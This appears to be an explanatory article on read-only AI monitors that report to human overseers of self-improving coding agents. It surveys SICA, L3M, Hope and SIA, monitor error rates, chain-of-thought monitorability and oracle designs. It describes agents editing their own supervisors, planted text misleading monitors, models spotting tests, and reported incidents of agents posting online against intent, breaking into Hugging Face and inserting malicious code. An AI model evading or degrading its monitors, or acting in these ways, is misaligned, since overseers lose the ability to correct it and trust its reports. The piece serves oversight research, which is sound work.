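# AI monitors that read a self-improving agent's outputs and report only to a human overseer

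## Self-improving agents and the monitor that watches them

An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it act, for instance by running commands or editing files. A self-improving agent changes its own code, prompts, memory or weights to perform better later. Most self-improving agents so far write software. Since agents are also software, an agent that can repair other programs can usually work on its own code too.

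Such a system is hard to supervise because a person who inspects version 1 learns little about version 15, and new versions can arrive faster than anyone is willing to read them. One proposal is to have a second AI system, the monitor, do the reading. The monitor may read and judge what the agent produces but may not change anything, and it reports only to a human overseer, who decides what to do. No published system seems to combine all of these restrictions, so the evidence comes from systems that have some of them, and it matters which ones each system has.

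### What an agent can change in itself

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) writes an agent as a pair, A = (θ, Σ). The weights, θ, are the numbers inside the language model that training adjusts. The scaffold, Σ, is the program around the model that gives it prompts, tools and memory (some papers call it the "harness"). The survey counts memory as part of the scaffold, but for monitoring it helps to treat memory separately, because code changes come as occasional edits while memory can grow after every task.

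A change to the scaffold's code is the easiest kind to inspect because it takes the form of a diff, a list of removed and added lines that anyone can read before the new version runs and can undo afterwards. There is decent evidence that a language model can learn a lot from reading code changes. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) had an agent write several improvements, each on a separate copy of the same parent version. The agent then read the resulting programs and rebuilt the compatible parts as one successor, without running any candidate on a benchmark task. Its score on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair, rose from 60.0% to 85.6%. Two rival systems that use task results to guide their search reached 86.7% and 88.3%. Reading was therefore nearly as good as testing for picking useful changes, though the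 experiment measured only usefulness. The method also relied on automatic checks that a new version compiles, runs and stays within the permitted scope, and performance collapsed when the researchers removed them.

An inspector can miss security problems in code it is able to read. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested agents that build their own collection of tools. Agents running on top models of the time wrote and reused tools with potential security holes in over 76% of cases. When the researchers offered malicious tools from outside, the agents failed to spot and reject them nearly 93% of the time, even though they could read the code.

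Memory usually consists of short notes in plain English, which seem even easier to check, but a clear note can still do damage. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, ran two published memory methods on web-browsing tasks and then reviewed the notes by hand. The agents kept advising themselves to use a site's API, its interface for other programs, although they had only a browser. A reader who did not know about that limit would have found the advice sensible. The methods were also unstable, and the spread between repeated runs grew in 17 of 24 comparisons. With the tasks in their usual order, roughly from easy to hard, the better method gained 1.5 points over an agent without memory, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. Shuffling the tasks lowered performance by 4.5 points.

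In the more worrying memory result, also from Shao and colleagues, a coding agent worked through a standard set of software bugs for three rounds and distilled strategies from its own attempts. Before this, the agent refused 99.4% of harmful coding requests. With the strategies in its context, it refused 54.4%, and the rate at which harmful requests succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Its weights had not changed. Since the strategies were about fixing bugs, a monitor that checked each one for harmful content might well have passed them all.

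When an agent changes its own weights, the monitor has no text to read. It can test the model before and after the change, but this only detects problems that someone thought to test for. For example, Shao and colleagues found that every model they checked became less safe after training on data it had generated itself. In the one method they followed over 200 training steps, the decline was gradual.

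A monitor could also read the training data, but this can miss traits that a model picks up from them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. A model instructed to be obsessed with cats writes out sequences of numbers, and a second model trained only on those numbers sometimes expresses a fondness for cats too. The data never mention cats, so reading them would not warn anyone. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports the effect in all eight of the new training tasks it covers. The first paper's title suggests that LoRA causes the effect. LoRA is a training method that saves compute by adjusting a small add-on instead of the whole model. If it is the cause, the effect may be narrower than it first looked, but a system that retrains itself often is likely to use a method that saves compute.

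The remaining option is to compare the old model with the new one, which researchers call model diffing. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) runs both models on the same ordinary web text. At each position, it subtracts the old model's score for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) from the new model's score and lists the tokens that rose most. It then finds the tokens that appear on these lists most often. For example, a model trained on documents about baking may favour "cake" even where the text has nothing to do with cake. The method needs only the two models' output scores, so a monitor without write permission could run it, provided somebody has kept the old model.

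When researchers planted hidden biases in models, one pass turned up words related to roughly a third of the biases. That gives an auditor a useful start, but the rate is too low to rely on. Human auditors have struggled too. Kocher and colleagues describe an exercise in which a team had to say which of five models were deliberately underperforming, and on what. The team got one of the five right. It is also unclear which diffing method a monitor should use. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that researchers score one leading method by how many individual inputs it catches and another by how well an AI agent describes the whole model, so the scores aren't comparable.

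### One system step by step

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, built a system that makes a good worked example, partly because it came with a supervising model of its own. The system, SICA for short, rewrites its scaffold and leaves the weights alone. It runs as follows:

1. Run the current version on a set of benchmarks and store its score, cost and time in an archive.
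2. Pick the version in the archive with the best record so far.
3. Give that version the archive and the code, and tell it to find an improvement and implement it. The result is the next version.
4. Go back to the start.

Earlier work used one agent to do the tasks and a separate, fixed agent to improve it. In SICA the same agent does both, so getting better at coding should also make it better at editing itself. One recorded improvement run took about ten minutes. A sub-agent compared past versions, looked at the problems they had done best and worst on, and suggested a feature. Another sub-agent wrote the feature and debugged it until it passed tests that the same sub-agent had written, and a third tested it again.

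"Best" means highest utility, which the researchers compute from the benchmark score (between 0 and 1), the cost in dollars and the time in seconds:

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, cost/10)) + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, time/300))

If the agent reaches the 300-second limit, its U is halved. A version that scores 0.5 at a cost of 2 dollars and 120 seconds per problem gets 0.25 for the score, 0.20 for cost and 0.15 for speed, for a total of 0.60. A version that solved everything but used the full 10 dollars and nearly all of the 300 seconds would earn 0.5, and so would one that instantly returned nothing, free of charge. The formula does not include safety, although Robeyns and colleagues note that one could add safety tests to the benchmark set.

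Over 15 rounds, at a cost of about 7,000 dollars, SICA's score on 50 questions from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs, rose from 17% to 53%. The rise was uneven, with scores of 47% at version 9, 27% at version 13 and the peak of 53% at version 14. With only 50 questions, a change of seven points either way could easily be chance, but a rise of 36 points is unlikely to be. It is less clear what the rise means, because the five-minute limit probably held the first version below what its model could do, and the researchers say much of the early gain came from faster and cheaper file editing. SICA barely improved on mathematics and science questions, where one of the underlying models was already strong on its own.

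These are 2025 results with 2024 and early-2025 models, and the field has changed a good deal since. *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) treats SWE-bench Verified as a historical benchmark because it no longer separates the best coding systems. The paper describes an agent, Hope, that had been running in public for 161 days by 6 August 2026. In that time, Hope had interacted with about 3,600 people and made 1,085 changes to its own code. People can complain and make suggestions, but Hope chooses which changes to pursue.

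Other systems have begun to change the agent's weights as well. In *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026), a language model decides after each round whether to rewrite the agent's scaffold or retrain its weights using LoRA. On a test of sorting Chinese criminal cases under 191 charges, scaffold edits raised the agent's score from 13.5% to 50.0%, and weight training then raised it to 70.1%.

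But people still write most of the loop. They choose the benchmarks and decide what counts as better. Liu and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Position* that this holds agents back, and that agents should plan and evaluate their own learning. If the field goes that way, a monitor will also have to read the agent's decisions about what to learn and how to measure it.

### SICA's supervising model

While SICA works, its scaffold calls a second language model to supervise it, every 30 seconds by default and also at key events. The supervising model receives the call graph, which shows which agent started which sub-agent, and the event stream of messages, tool calls and results, with long passages shortened. It then fills in a form, stating whether the agent is making progress, whether it is looping, whether it needs a message and whether it should stop. The form also has room for notes that the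 supervising model can use the next time it is called.

Messages go straight into the agent's context, the text the model works from. The supervising model can also cancel an agent. Its instructions require at least one warning first and recommend cancelling sparingly, because a replacement often has to start from scratch. Robeyns and colleagues print a sample judgement in which a sub-agent had got stuck trying to install a program. The supervising model cancelled it and told the parent agent to try another sub-agent with clearer instructions.

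This is a sensible way to help the agent stay on task. The form has no question about whether a self-edit is safe, though the researchers say that one could prompt the supervising model to watch for other behaviour, or run it on a different language model from the agent's.

The oversight code is in the same code base as everything else, and the agent may edit it. None of the 14 edits the researchers list mentions the supervising model. Still, the utility formula rewards versions that are cheap and quick, and a model call every 30 seconds costs money and does not always help the score. If those calls count towards the agent's cost, an edit that made them less frequent could look like an improvement.

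Robeyns and colleagues base much of their safety case on humans being able to see what the system does, through both a web interface and the supervising model. But they call observability mechanisms on their own "clearly inadequate" for systems that also update their weights, as SIA now does.

### Four conditions

The arrangement with a monitor that only reads and reports comes down to four conditions:

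1. **The monitor reads but cannot write.** It has read-only access: it can see the agent's outputs and records, and has no permission to change them or anything the agent uses.
2. **The monitor judges but cannot act.** It states findings and has no power to stop, correct or instruct the agent.
3. **The monitor reports only to the human.** The reporting line, the route a finding takes to whoever may act on it, runs to the overseer and nowhere else.
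4. **The agent cannot modify the monitor.** That covers the monitor's code and instructions, the model it runs on and how often it runs.

SICA's supervising model fully meets none of these conditions. It reads widely, but its messages also enter the agent's context, and it can cancel runs. It sends its findings to the agents themselves. A human can look in through the web interface but isn't sent a report. The agent can also rewrite the supervising model.

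A system can meet some of the conditions without meeting others, so partial systems are worth studying. Hope's designers put most of their effort into keeping controls out of the agent's reach. The spending limit sits outside the agent, the program that launches the agent handles the operator's stop command before the agent processes it, and ordinary write tools cannot change the files that hold the governing rules. These measures come fairly close to providing a supervisor that the agent cannot modify, though the owner can choose a mode in which the agent may edit protected files after review. Hope's reviewers can also refuse a change, which makes them about as far as possible from a monitor that only reports to a human overseer.

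### What the monitor is not

People give the name "monitor" to several neighbouring things, and evidence about one of them does not carry over to the others automatically.

Ren and colleagues note in their survey that self-improving agents increasingly act as self-critics, producing feedback on their own work. This feedback shapes the next version, but the agent may overlook the same problems in its criticism as in its work. Using a separate system to review the work only partly solves this, because the reviewer may have the same weaknesses. Razzhigaev and colleagues warn that their reviewing models can share blind spots with the agent they review.

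An approval gate decides whether a change goes ahead. In Hope, the gate is a panel of language models that reads each proposed change to the code and can block it. Other designs use a statistical test instead. A wrong verdict from a gate blocks a good change or lets a bad one through, whereas a wrong verdict from a monitor misinforms the overseer, who then decides what to do.

Reward models also evaluate an agent's outputs, but training then pushes the agent towards outputs that score highly, so the agent adapts to the reward model. A monitor's findings are supposed to stay out of training altogether.

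Finally, some supervisors hand out work. SICA's main agent, for example, splits up a problem and tells sub-agents what to do. SIA's Feedback-Agent, the model that chooses between scaffold and weight changes, is more relevant here because it reads what a monitor would need, the complete log of every run, with each prompt, response and tool call. When it edits the scaffold, it writes a report on what went wrong and then writes the next version of the agent. If it only wrote the report and sent it to a human, it would be close to the monitor described here. If it were used as a monitor now, it would be reviewing its own edits.

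### Counting a monitor's mistakes

Whether a monitor is any good is partly a matter of counting, and three rates do most of the work. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 edits to itself, of which 20 contain a real fault, and the monitor reads them all. The numbers are invented:

| | Monitor flags it | Monitor does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty edits | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Faultless edits | 49 | 931 | 980 |
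| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Recall, the share of real faults that the monitor flags, is 80% (16 of 20). The false-positive rate, the share of faultless cases that it flags, is 5% (49 of 980). Precision, the share of flagged cases that are real faults, is about 25% (16 of 65).

Three out of four reports to the overseer are false alarms, even though the first two figures are respectable, because faultless edits so outnumber faulty ones that the small share wrongly flagged exceeds the number of real finds. If 200 of the 1,000 edits were faulty, 160 of the same monitor's 200 flags would be right, a precision of 80%. Precision measured on a test set full of planted faults is therefore a poor guide to what an overseer will see in ordinary use.

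For Hope, Razzhigaev and colleagues count 1,522 reviewed attempts at self-editing in 161 days, or nine to ten a day. At that rate, the 1,000 edits in the table would take about fifteen weeks, and the overseer would get a report every day or two, most of them wrong. They also give a recent block rate of 63.5% for the review panel. This measures only how often the panel objected, not whether the panel was strict or the agent careless. Working out the panel's recall or precision would take an independent check of which edits, blocked or not, were faulty.

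## Read-only access: what the monitor sees and cannot touch

A monitor can only flag faults that leave a trace in the records it reads, so its recall depends first on which records it gets. Whoever sets up the monitor has to decide which records to show it and make sure it cannot change them.

### What there is to read

An agent that repairs software and rewrites parts of itself between jobs leaves at least seven kinds of evidence, and each can reveal a fault that probably wouldn't show up in the others.

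| The monitor reads | A fault that may show up only there |
|---|---|
| Final outputs | A repair that runs without errors but solves the wrong problem |
| Code differences between versions | A security hole in a new tool that the agent has not used yet |
| Memory entries | A bad lesson that the agent has stored but not yet followed |
| Tool calls | Damage on the way to a correct answer, such as deleting a file that someone still needed |
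| Chain of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it answers or acts) | A bad reason for an ordinary-looking step, such as choosing a repair because it will satisfy a faulty test |
| Benchmark results | A small loss of skill spread over hundreds of tasks |
| Network logs | A connection to an outside server that the agent's own account leaves out |

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, treats monitoring an agent's actions alone, meaning its outputs and tool calls, as the minimum. This works when a harmful action is obviously incriminating, such as wiping a customer database. Picking a slightly weaker test is incriminating only if the monitor has information about why the agent picked it.

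A group of OpenAI agents left about 18,000 posts on the public internet, mostly on an old German wiki, and shared answers there during a research task, although OpenAI had meant them to read the internet and not write to it. The wiki keeps its edit history, so anyone can read nearly everything they posted. But as collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* points out, the history contains only what the agents wrote to each other. Their chain of thought, which OpenAI keeps internally, would probably reveal much more about their motives.

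Experiments also support letting the monitor read the chain of thought. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, found that monitors that could read it did better in practical settings than monitors that saw only actions. When a weak model monitored a strong one, giving the monitor more time to think helped, and it helped more if the monitor could read the agent's reasoning. That is encouraging for this arrangement, because a self-improving agent may well become more capable than a monitor that stays the same.

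A monitor has to know the agent's environment to judge a memory entry. Ye and colleagues say the web-browsing agents' memories contained useless advice about APIs partly because nobody had told the model writing them that the agents could use only a browser. Ambiguous tasks also produced wrong lessons, which carried over to later tasks. Supplying clearer descriptions, scoring criteria and feedback from the environment, all of which a monitor would also need, recovered 31% of the loss the agents suffered when the tasks were shuffled.

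Benchmark scores can vary by several points between runs of the same agent. On 180 tasks involving the code-hosting site GitLab, Ye and colleagues ran an agent three times without any memory, and its best and worst scores differed by 4.4 percentage points. With one of the memory methods, the gap was 7.8 points. If a monitor sees only one score per version, a five-point drop is therefore weak evidence that the new version is worse, and the monitor needs scores from repeated runs.

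### When the weights change

New weights give the monitor no text to read, so apart from model diffing, the main option is to test how the agent behaves.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes three methods. The first is to run fixed sets of test situations on each model generation and compare the results. For GPT-6.2, the tests covered, among other things, whether agents get round explicit refusals, hide obstacles from users or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. The second is to monitor models during training and in real use. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI tracks how often signs of misalignment appear from one training step to the next, which could help detect the kind of gradual decline in safety that Shao and colleagues found. The third is to have AI agents search for bad behaviour.

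The natural way to test a self-improving agent is to run the same tests on a fixed earlier version (the baseline) and on every new version. The monitor's access stays read-only if it tests a copy, because nothing reaches the working agent.

Models can recognise tests, which complicates testing. OpenAI found that models that reasoned a lot about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one might expect the opposite. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests were useful for ranking models even though they did not accurately predict how often each would misbehave.

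A monitor that compares versions of an agent mostly needs to rank them. But OpenAI also notes that a test environment can look realistic to one generation of models and obviously artificial to the next. Version 15 of an agent might therefore score differently from version 1 only because it is better at spotting tests. The monitor would report a change in behaviour, and the overseer could not easily tell whether the change also applies outside the test.

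### Permissions and prompts

Giving a monitor no write access is safer than telling it in its prompt not to change anything, because it then cannot make changes even if it tries. A prompt instruction is quicker to add, and a capable model will usually follow it. But the model can misread the instruction or be swayed by other text in its context, and a monitor reads a lot of other text. SICA's supervising model works under this kind of rule, a prompt instruction to warn an agent before cancelling it.

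Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, describe a scaffold from Amazon that enforces limits in this way. They built it for agents that write new tools for themselves. It works as follows:

1. A human writes a grant, which lists what an agent may do: which network addresses it can reach, which branches of a project it can change, and so on.
2. When the agent starts, the scaffold creates a token for each permission in the grant. A token is a value that only one specific part of the program can create.
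3. Every operation that touches files, the network or the language model needs a token. The scaffold offers the agent only those tools that its tokens cover.
4. If the agent wants to start a child agent, the scaffold compares the child's proposed grant with the parent's and refuses anything wider.

If an agent reads in a project file that it is allowed to push code to the main version, it may try, but the attempt will fail because its permissions have not changed. Tools that the agent writes for itself run under the tokens it already holds. Each tool must also declare which kinds of operation it uses, and the scaffold rejects any tool that uses others. A monitor could therefore find out what a new tool is able to do without relying on its own reading of the code. This is useful because agents have often missed security problems in tools they could read.

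L3M is written in Lean, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs, and the researchers prove several of these limits, including that no agent can issue a grant to itself. The researchers note that the proofs cover individual checks, not the whole system, and assume that the human withholds a very broad permission called "wild", which lets an agent run commands without the usual confinement. The limits also do not stop an agent from doing damage with the permissions it has.

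The most useful part of L3M for a monitor is the Log. Every agent's Log contains its starting instructions, its messages, its tool calls and their results, and any changes to its permissions or budget. A parent agent can read the Logs of all its descendants, along with the files that hold their instructions, lasting memories and self-written tools. L3M stores all this in Git, a version-control system, and the Git token never lets any agent write to a Log. So a parent that serves as monitor can see most of the evidence in the table above but cannot alter the record of what happened.

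An L3M parent can do more than read. It can also send messages to its descendants and issue grants to its children. The permission to inspect other agents includes the power to retire them, which means shutting them down permanently. Making a monitor read-only would require separating these powers, which L3M as described does not do.

Eisenach and colleagues sketch a design in which a parent agent reads the Logs of two code-reviewing agents and proposes new versions of the instructions they share. The proposal stays on the parent's own branch until a human publishes it, because no agent has permission to change the shared instructions. The researchers report no measured gain from this design. An operator could use the same mechanism to protect a monitor's judging criteria by storing them where neither the agent nor the monitor has permission to write. The operator could also hide the test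 questions from the agent.

L3M also suggests a way around one limitation of read-only access. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors do better if someone asks the agent follow-up questions and passes on the reasoning behind its replies. A read-only monitor can't question the working agent, because the question would enter the agent's context and might change what it does next. But L3M can start a new agent from any point in another agent's Log, so an overseer could question this copy without disturbing the original.

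### Who writes the record

Read-only access prevents the monitor from altering a record, but the record may already be wrong. Agents write many of the records a monitor would naturally read, including summaries of finished work, memory notes and explanations of code changes. These records can be incomplete even when the agent doesn't intend to deceive. For instance, when an L3M agent proposes a risky action, a reviewing model reads the action and the agent's stated reason for it. Eisenach and colleagues warn that the reason may leave out where a value came from or what private data a request contains. Agents' records can also be false, as some were in the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

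A record is more trustworthy if something other than the agent writes it. In L3M, only the scaffold writes the Log, and it records each action before the action starts. It never deletes anything, even when a human rolls the agent back to an earlier point. A crash can still leave an action in the Log without its result.

This protection works only if the agent cannot rewrite the part of the scaffold that keeps the Log. L3M's agents can add new tools to the scaffold but have no permission to change its core. SICA's agent does have that permission, so it could cut down even an equally careful log, perhaps only because shorter logs cost less. For self-improving agents, one therefore needs to know who can edit the part of the scaffold that writes the log.

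Network logs can be even more independent, because equipment outside the agent can record the traffic. Simon Willison, a technology blogger who follows incidents with AI agents, prefers such records to an AI monitor. In an interview relayed by Cadena 3's *¿La solución para agentes de IA rebeldes?*, he argues for detailed logs of what an agent is doing, which people can analyse with ordinary tools. Inc. Russia, relaying the same remarks, specifies logs of network activity. Willison worries that a misbehaving agent may try to fool another AI if it suspects that AI is watching it. He also thinks that much of what went wrong at OpenAI and Anthropic was poor basic security, since neither company watched its agents' network traffic closely enough.

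The forum post *Rogue AI agents* reports that during a UK AISI test, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and standard security monitoring caught it. The test deliberately gave the agent a lot of freedom, so it is weak evidence of how often this would happen elsewhere, but it shows that ordinary tools can catch serious misbehaviour by an advanced agent.

Network logs seem unlikely to be enough for monitoring a self-improving agent. A bad memory note or a security hole in an unused tool produces no unusual traffic. A log may show that the agent contacted a permitted address without showing that it sent private data there. The volume of data is also a problem. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research and one of the investigators of the Hugging Face incident, said there was too much data to understand what had happened without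 relying on AI.

Willison's argument is better taken as advice about what an AI monitor should read. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, is integrating its monitor, Watcher, into a gateway made by the networking company Tailscale. The gateway sits between an agent and the language model it calls, so the monitor can get its record from there instead of from the agent. Watcher can also reject actions, but a read-only monitor could use the same source.

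Few organisations seem to use such monitors yet. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks computer-security threats, wrote after the Hugging Face incident that tools for observing agents in real time were not yet standard practice, even at the companies building the agents. It recommends a tool that collects records partly from session files on disk, which are a good source as long as the agent has no permission to edit them.

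### When the agent's text influences the monitor

Read-only access limits what goes from the monitor to the agent, but not what goes from the agent to the monitor. A language model takes in its instructions and the material it is judging as one stream of text, so a comment in that material such as "the security team has approved this change" may affect its judgement even if the comment is false. The agent may include such a comment without trying to deceive anyone. It may have copied the comment from elsewhere or, if the monitor's verdicts feed back into training, it may have learned which outputs tend to pass.

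L3M includes a pattern for this problem, which the researchers call a quarantined reader. Their example is an agent that sorts bug reports from the public, in which anyone could plant an instruction. A small program gives the text of a report to a fresh model with an empty grant and asks it one question, such as whether the report describes a fault in a particular component. The program passes only "yes", "no" or "unclear" to the agent, which never reads the report itself, and turns any other reply into "unclear".

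Each call has three possible answers, so it can pass on at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits of information. A hundred calls could pass on about 158 bits, roughly as much as 20 typed characters. This assumes that no information gets through in other ways, such as through the model's response time.

The pattern protects whatever acts on the answer but not the answer itself, and Eisenach and colleagues say that a wrong "no" is still wrong. This is a serious limitation for a monitor, because the verdict is all it produces. If the agent's text leads the model reading it to reply "no fault", the overseer receives that misleading verdict.

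These restrictions are still worth having. If a text misleads a monitor that holds no permissions, the monitor may give a wrong verdict but can do no other damage, and it cannot pass the agent's prose on to the overseer. The drawback is that the overseer gets a verdict without an explanation. As a compromise, the monitor could add the number of the log entry that prompted its verdict, so that the human can look up the original. With 1,000 entries to choose from, this would raise the limit from 1.6 bits to about 11.6, still far too little to carry a persuasive argument.

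L3M's reviewing model has to state its verdict on a line in a fixed format. If the line is missing, or the model cannot be reached, the scaffold treats the action as risky. A monitor should probably follow the same rule, so that a text that confuses it still gets flagged.

Another option is to show the monitor less of what the agent writes. A monitor that reads only tool calls and network logs gives the agent fewer chances to explain itself, but it also doesn't see the chain of thought, which is currently the most informative evidence. A sensible hedge would be to run one monitor with the agent's reasoning and another without it, and have the overseer examine the cases where they disagree.

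### Whether the chain of thought will stay readable

How much read-only access helps depends on monitorability, which UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well we can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere recommended monitoring the chain of thought, but warned that this would miss some misbehaviour and that the opportunity to do it might not last.

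*Loss of Oversight*, which UK AISI published in May 2026, examines how oversight of AI systems might be lost. Taylor and colleagues drew on interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, charities and universities, a literature review, and their own analysis. They concluded that today's oversight methods work largely because of features that AI systems happen to have, such as reasoning in readable text, and that many of these features are likely to erode unless someone intervenes. They list more than twenty ways this could happen.

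Changes to memory and learning matter most here. Current agents mostly store their memories as text. Future ones might store them as lists of numbers, or keep updating their weights between sessions. Either change would leave the monitor with less evidence of how the agent is improving itself. Methods that examine a model's internal activity could fill some of the gap, but Taylor and colleagues do not think they are mature enough yet.

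UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* reports that experts were split on whether models that reason entirely in their internal state, without writing anything down, will replace today's models. They also disagreed about whether watching actions, together with safeguards such as blocking or undoing suspicious steps, will be enough to prevent harm. A monitor that only reads could not use those safeguards itself, so it would lose more of its effectiveness than most systems if models stopped writing down their reasoning.

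By December 2026, UK AISI was using its pre-release tests of new models to track the features that monitoring relies on. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of these features were weakening, some faster than the team had expected. This is stronger evidence than the interviews because it concerns models that already exist.

Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* reports OpenAI as saying that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, and that the company did not intend this. OpenAI denied that Astra reasons in a hidden layer and disputed a press report that a new technique had made its thoughts less transparent. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that monitoring models' thoughts would continue to get harder. AI companies may also withhold the chain of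 thought from outside operators to stop competitors from training models on it.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measures how well models perform without writing out a chain of thought, and how far they can control what they write in one. A model that performs well without a chain of thought may leave little to read, and one that controls it well may leave something less revealing. Models that predicted text better after their initial training also reasoned better without a chain of thought, as did models with certain changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase models' control over their chains of thought. The researchers call both measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but expect models to become harder to monitor as they grow more capable. Some agents improve themselves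 by training on model-generated data, so a self-improving agent could become harder to read as a side effect of getting better.

Operators have some control over how easy an agent is to monitor. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer chains of thought are usually easier to monitor, and that a smaller model that reasons at length can match a larger one that reasons briefly while being easier to monitor, although it uses more computing power overall. But a formula like SICA's, which rewards low cost and speed, would tend to push a self-improving agent towards versions that write less before they act. The monitor could at least count how much each version writes and report when the amount falls.

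## Judgement without the power to act

If a judgement-only monitor notices that an agent has given itself a tool with a security hole, it may report the problem but may not do anything about it. This is an odd restriction to place on the one system that reads everything the agent does, so it needs a good argument.

### Three premises

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A monitor that can act is a second system that people have to trust.
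2. Its mistakes would change the agent.
3. Decisions with consequences should stay with a human who can answer for them.

So the monitor should state what it finds and leave the rest to the overseer.

A misleading text could lead a monitor with the power to act to cancel useful work. Taking away that power limits the damage the monitor can do directly, but the overseer still has to trust it to catch faulty edits. In the invented example of 1,000 edits, an overseer who relies on the reports will probably never open the 935 edits that the monitor didn't flag, four of which were faulty.

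How much we should worry about trusting a monitor depends on how much power it has. The worry is strong if the monitor can rewrite the agent's code, because someone would then have to check the monitor's edits too, but much weaker if it can only pause the agent.

Mistakes matter more than usual in a self-improving system because later versions inherit them. Wrongly refusing one good edit does little harm, but a monitor that consistently refuses unfamiliar kinds of edits will gradually steer the agent towards familiar ones. Monitors do seem to have such biases. *Watcher*, Apollo Research's description of its monitor for coding agents, reports that GPT models tend to be overly suspicious and that Claude models can rely too much on their own reasoning.

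Reporting to a human helps only if the human checks the flagged edits. An overseer who undoes all 65 without checking them will lose 49 good ones, just as if the monitor had blocked them.

There are good reasons to make a human overseer accountable for deciding whether to stop the agent. People can ask the overseer to explain the decision, and the overseer may know things that the records don't show, such as that a hospital depends on the agent that night. But letting the agent continue also has consequences, and whoever set it up to run until somebody objects has already decided to let it run overnight. A human can also be accountable for a rule, made in advance, about when to stop the agent.

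Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give a separate reason for keeping a monitor passive: a capable agent might detect monitoring and change its behaviour. They describe a silent monitor that receives copies of the agent's actions, tool calls and network activity through a one-way channel. It does not question the agent, change its inputs, write to storage the agent can reach or intervene directly, and it sends its findings by a separate path. This is very close to the monitor discussed here, but Lu and Bengio give it only a paragraph and combine it with other controls that can stop the agent.

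### Oracles

The idea of making an AI safer by letting it only speak is older than today's language models. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined the "Oracle AI", which acts in the world only by answering questions. They considered a superintelligent system whose goals might be flawed, and found that even this narrow design presents considerable challenges.

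A monitor that can only report can still affect the agent, because people usually ask questions in order to act on the answers. If a monitor reports a security hole in version 12 and the overseer removes that version, the report has changed the agent. A monitor could in principle steer the agent's whole development by choosing which faults to mention and how alarming to make them sound.

The essay *Dreams of Friendliness* asks whether an oracle thinks about the consequences of its answers, and whether it cares about them as its users do. If it ignores consequences, it may truthfully report a fault without warning that the obvious repair would break something else. But if it cares about them, it has a reason to slant its answers.

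### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that an AI needs three things to be dangerous in the way they fear: intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and goals. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would be intelligent but have no goals, and could do little except answer questions. One part of it generates theories that explain the available data, and another uses those theories to estimate how probable an answer is.

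The system should also start each question with no memory of earlier ones, because an agent needs some lasting memory to pursue a goal. This makes it harder for a monitor to spot slow changes. Bengio and colleagues warn that feeding the system's outputs and new observations back into its next question would start to turn it into an agent. The monitor could still compare versions if a separate program gave it the agent's old records each time, but it should probably not store its own earlier judgements.

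A later paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), describes the training in more detail. Its central rule is that training must never reward the system, now called the Predictor, for the effects of its answers. If a monitor were rewarded whenever its reports led to fewer incidents, exaggerated reports might earn as much reward as accurate ones. The Predictor instead learns to match the probabilities that a fixed set of data supports. The results of using its answers can enter the data for a later training run, but only as more observations to explain.

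The data also keep claims apart from facts. If a company says its product is safe, the Predictor learns that the company said so, but not whether the product is safe. A monitor could usefully treat an agent's comment that an edit is harmless the same way.

The 2026 paper includes a proof that, under certain assumptions,

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

If all possible Predictors are sorted into bands by how well they meet the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any band. C is the most that training could multiply that share. As a hypothetical example, if at most one Predictor in a million were dangerous in any band and training could raise that share at most a hundredfold, the risk would be at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that both R and C should be small, because a dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a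 coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in training rewards that.

The paper makes an argument about a design, and it specifies the step that separates claims from facts only as a list of requirements. It also doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or text written to mislead the Predictor. The monitor's failures to catch the four faulty edits in the example could all have been honest mistakes, so an honest monitor would be a real gain but might still miss them.

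### The counterfactual oracle

Even an honest prediction can change what it predicts. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed an oracle that gains nothing from this. It works as follows:

1. Someone asks the oracle to predict a quantity F, such as a company's profit, and it gives an answer, o.
2. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer from everyone for good. An automatic check waits for the true value of F and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
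3. In all other cases, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.

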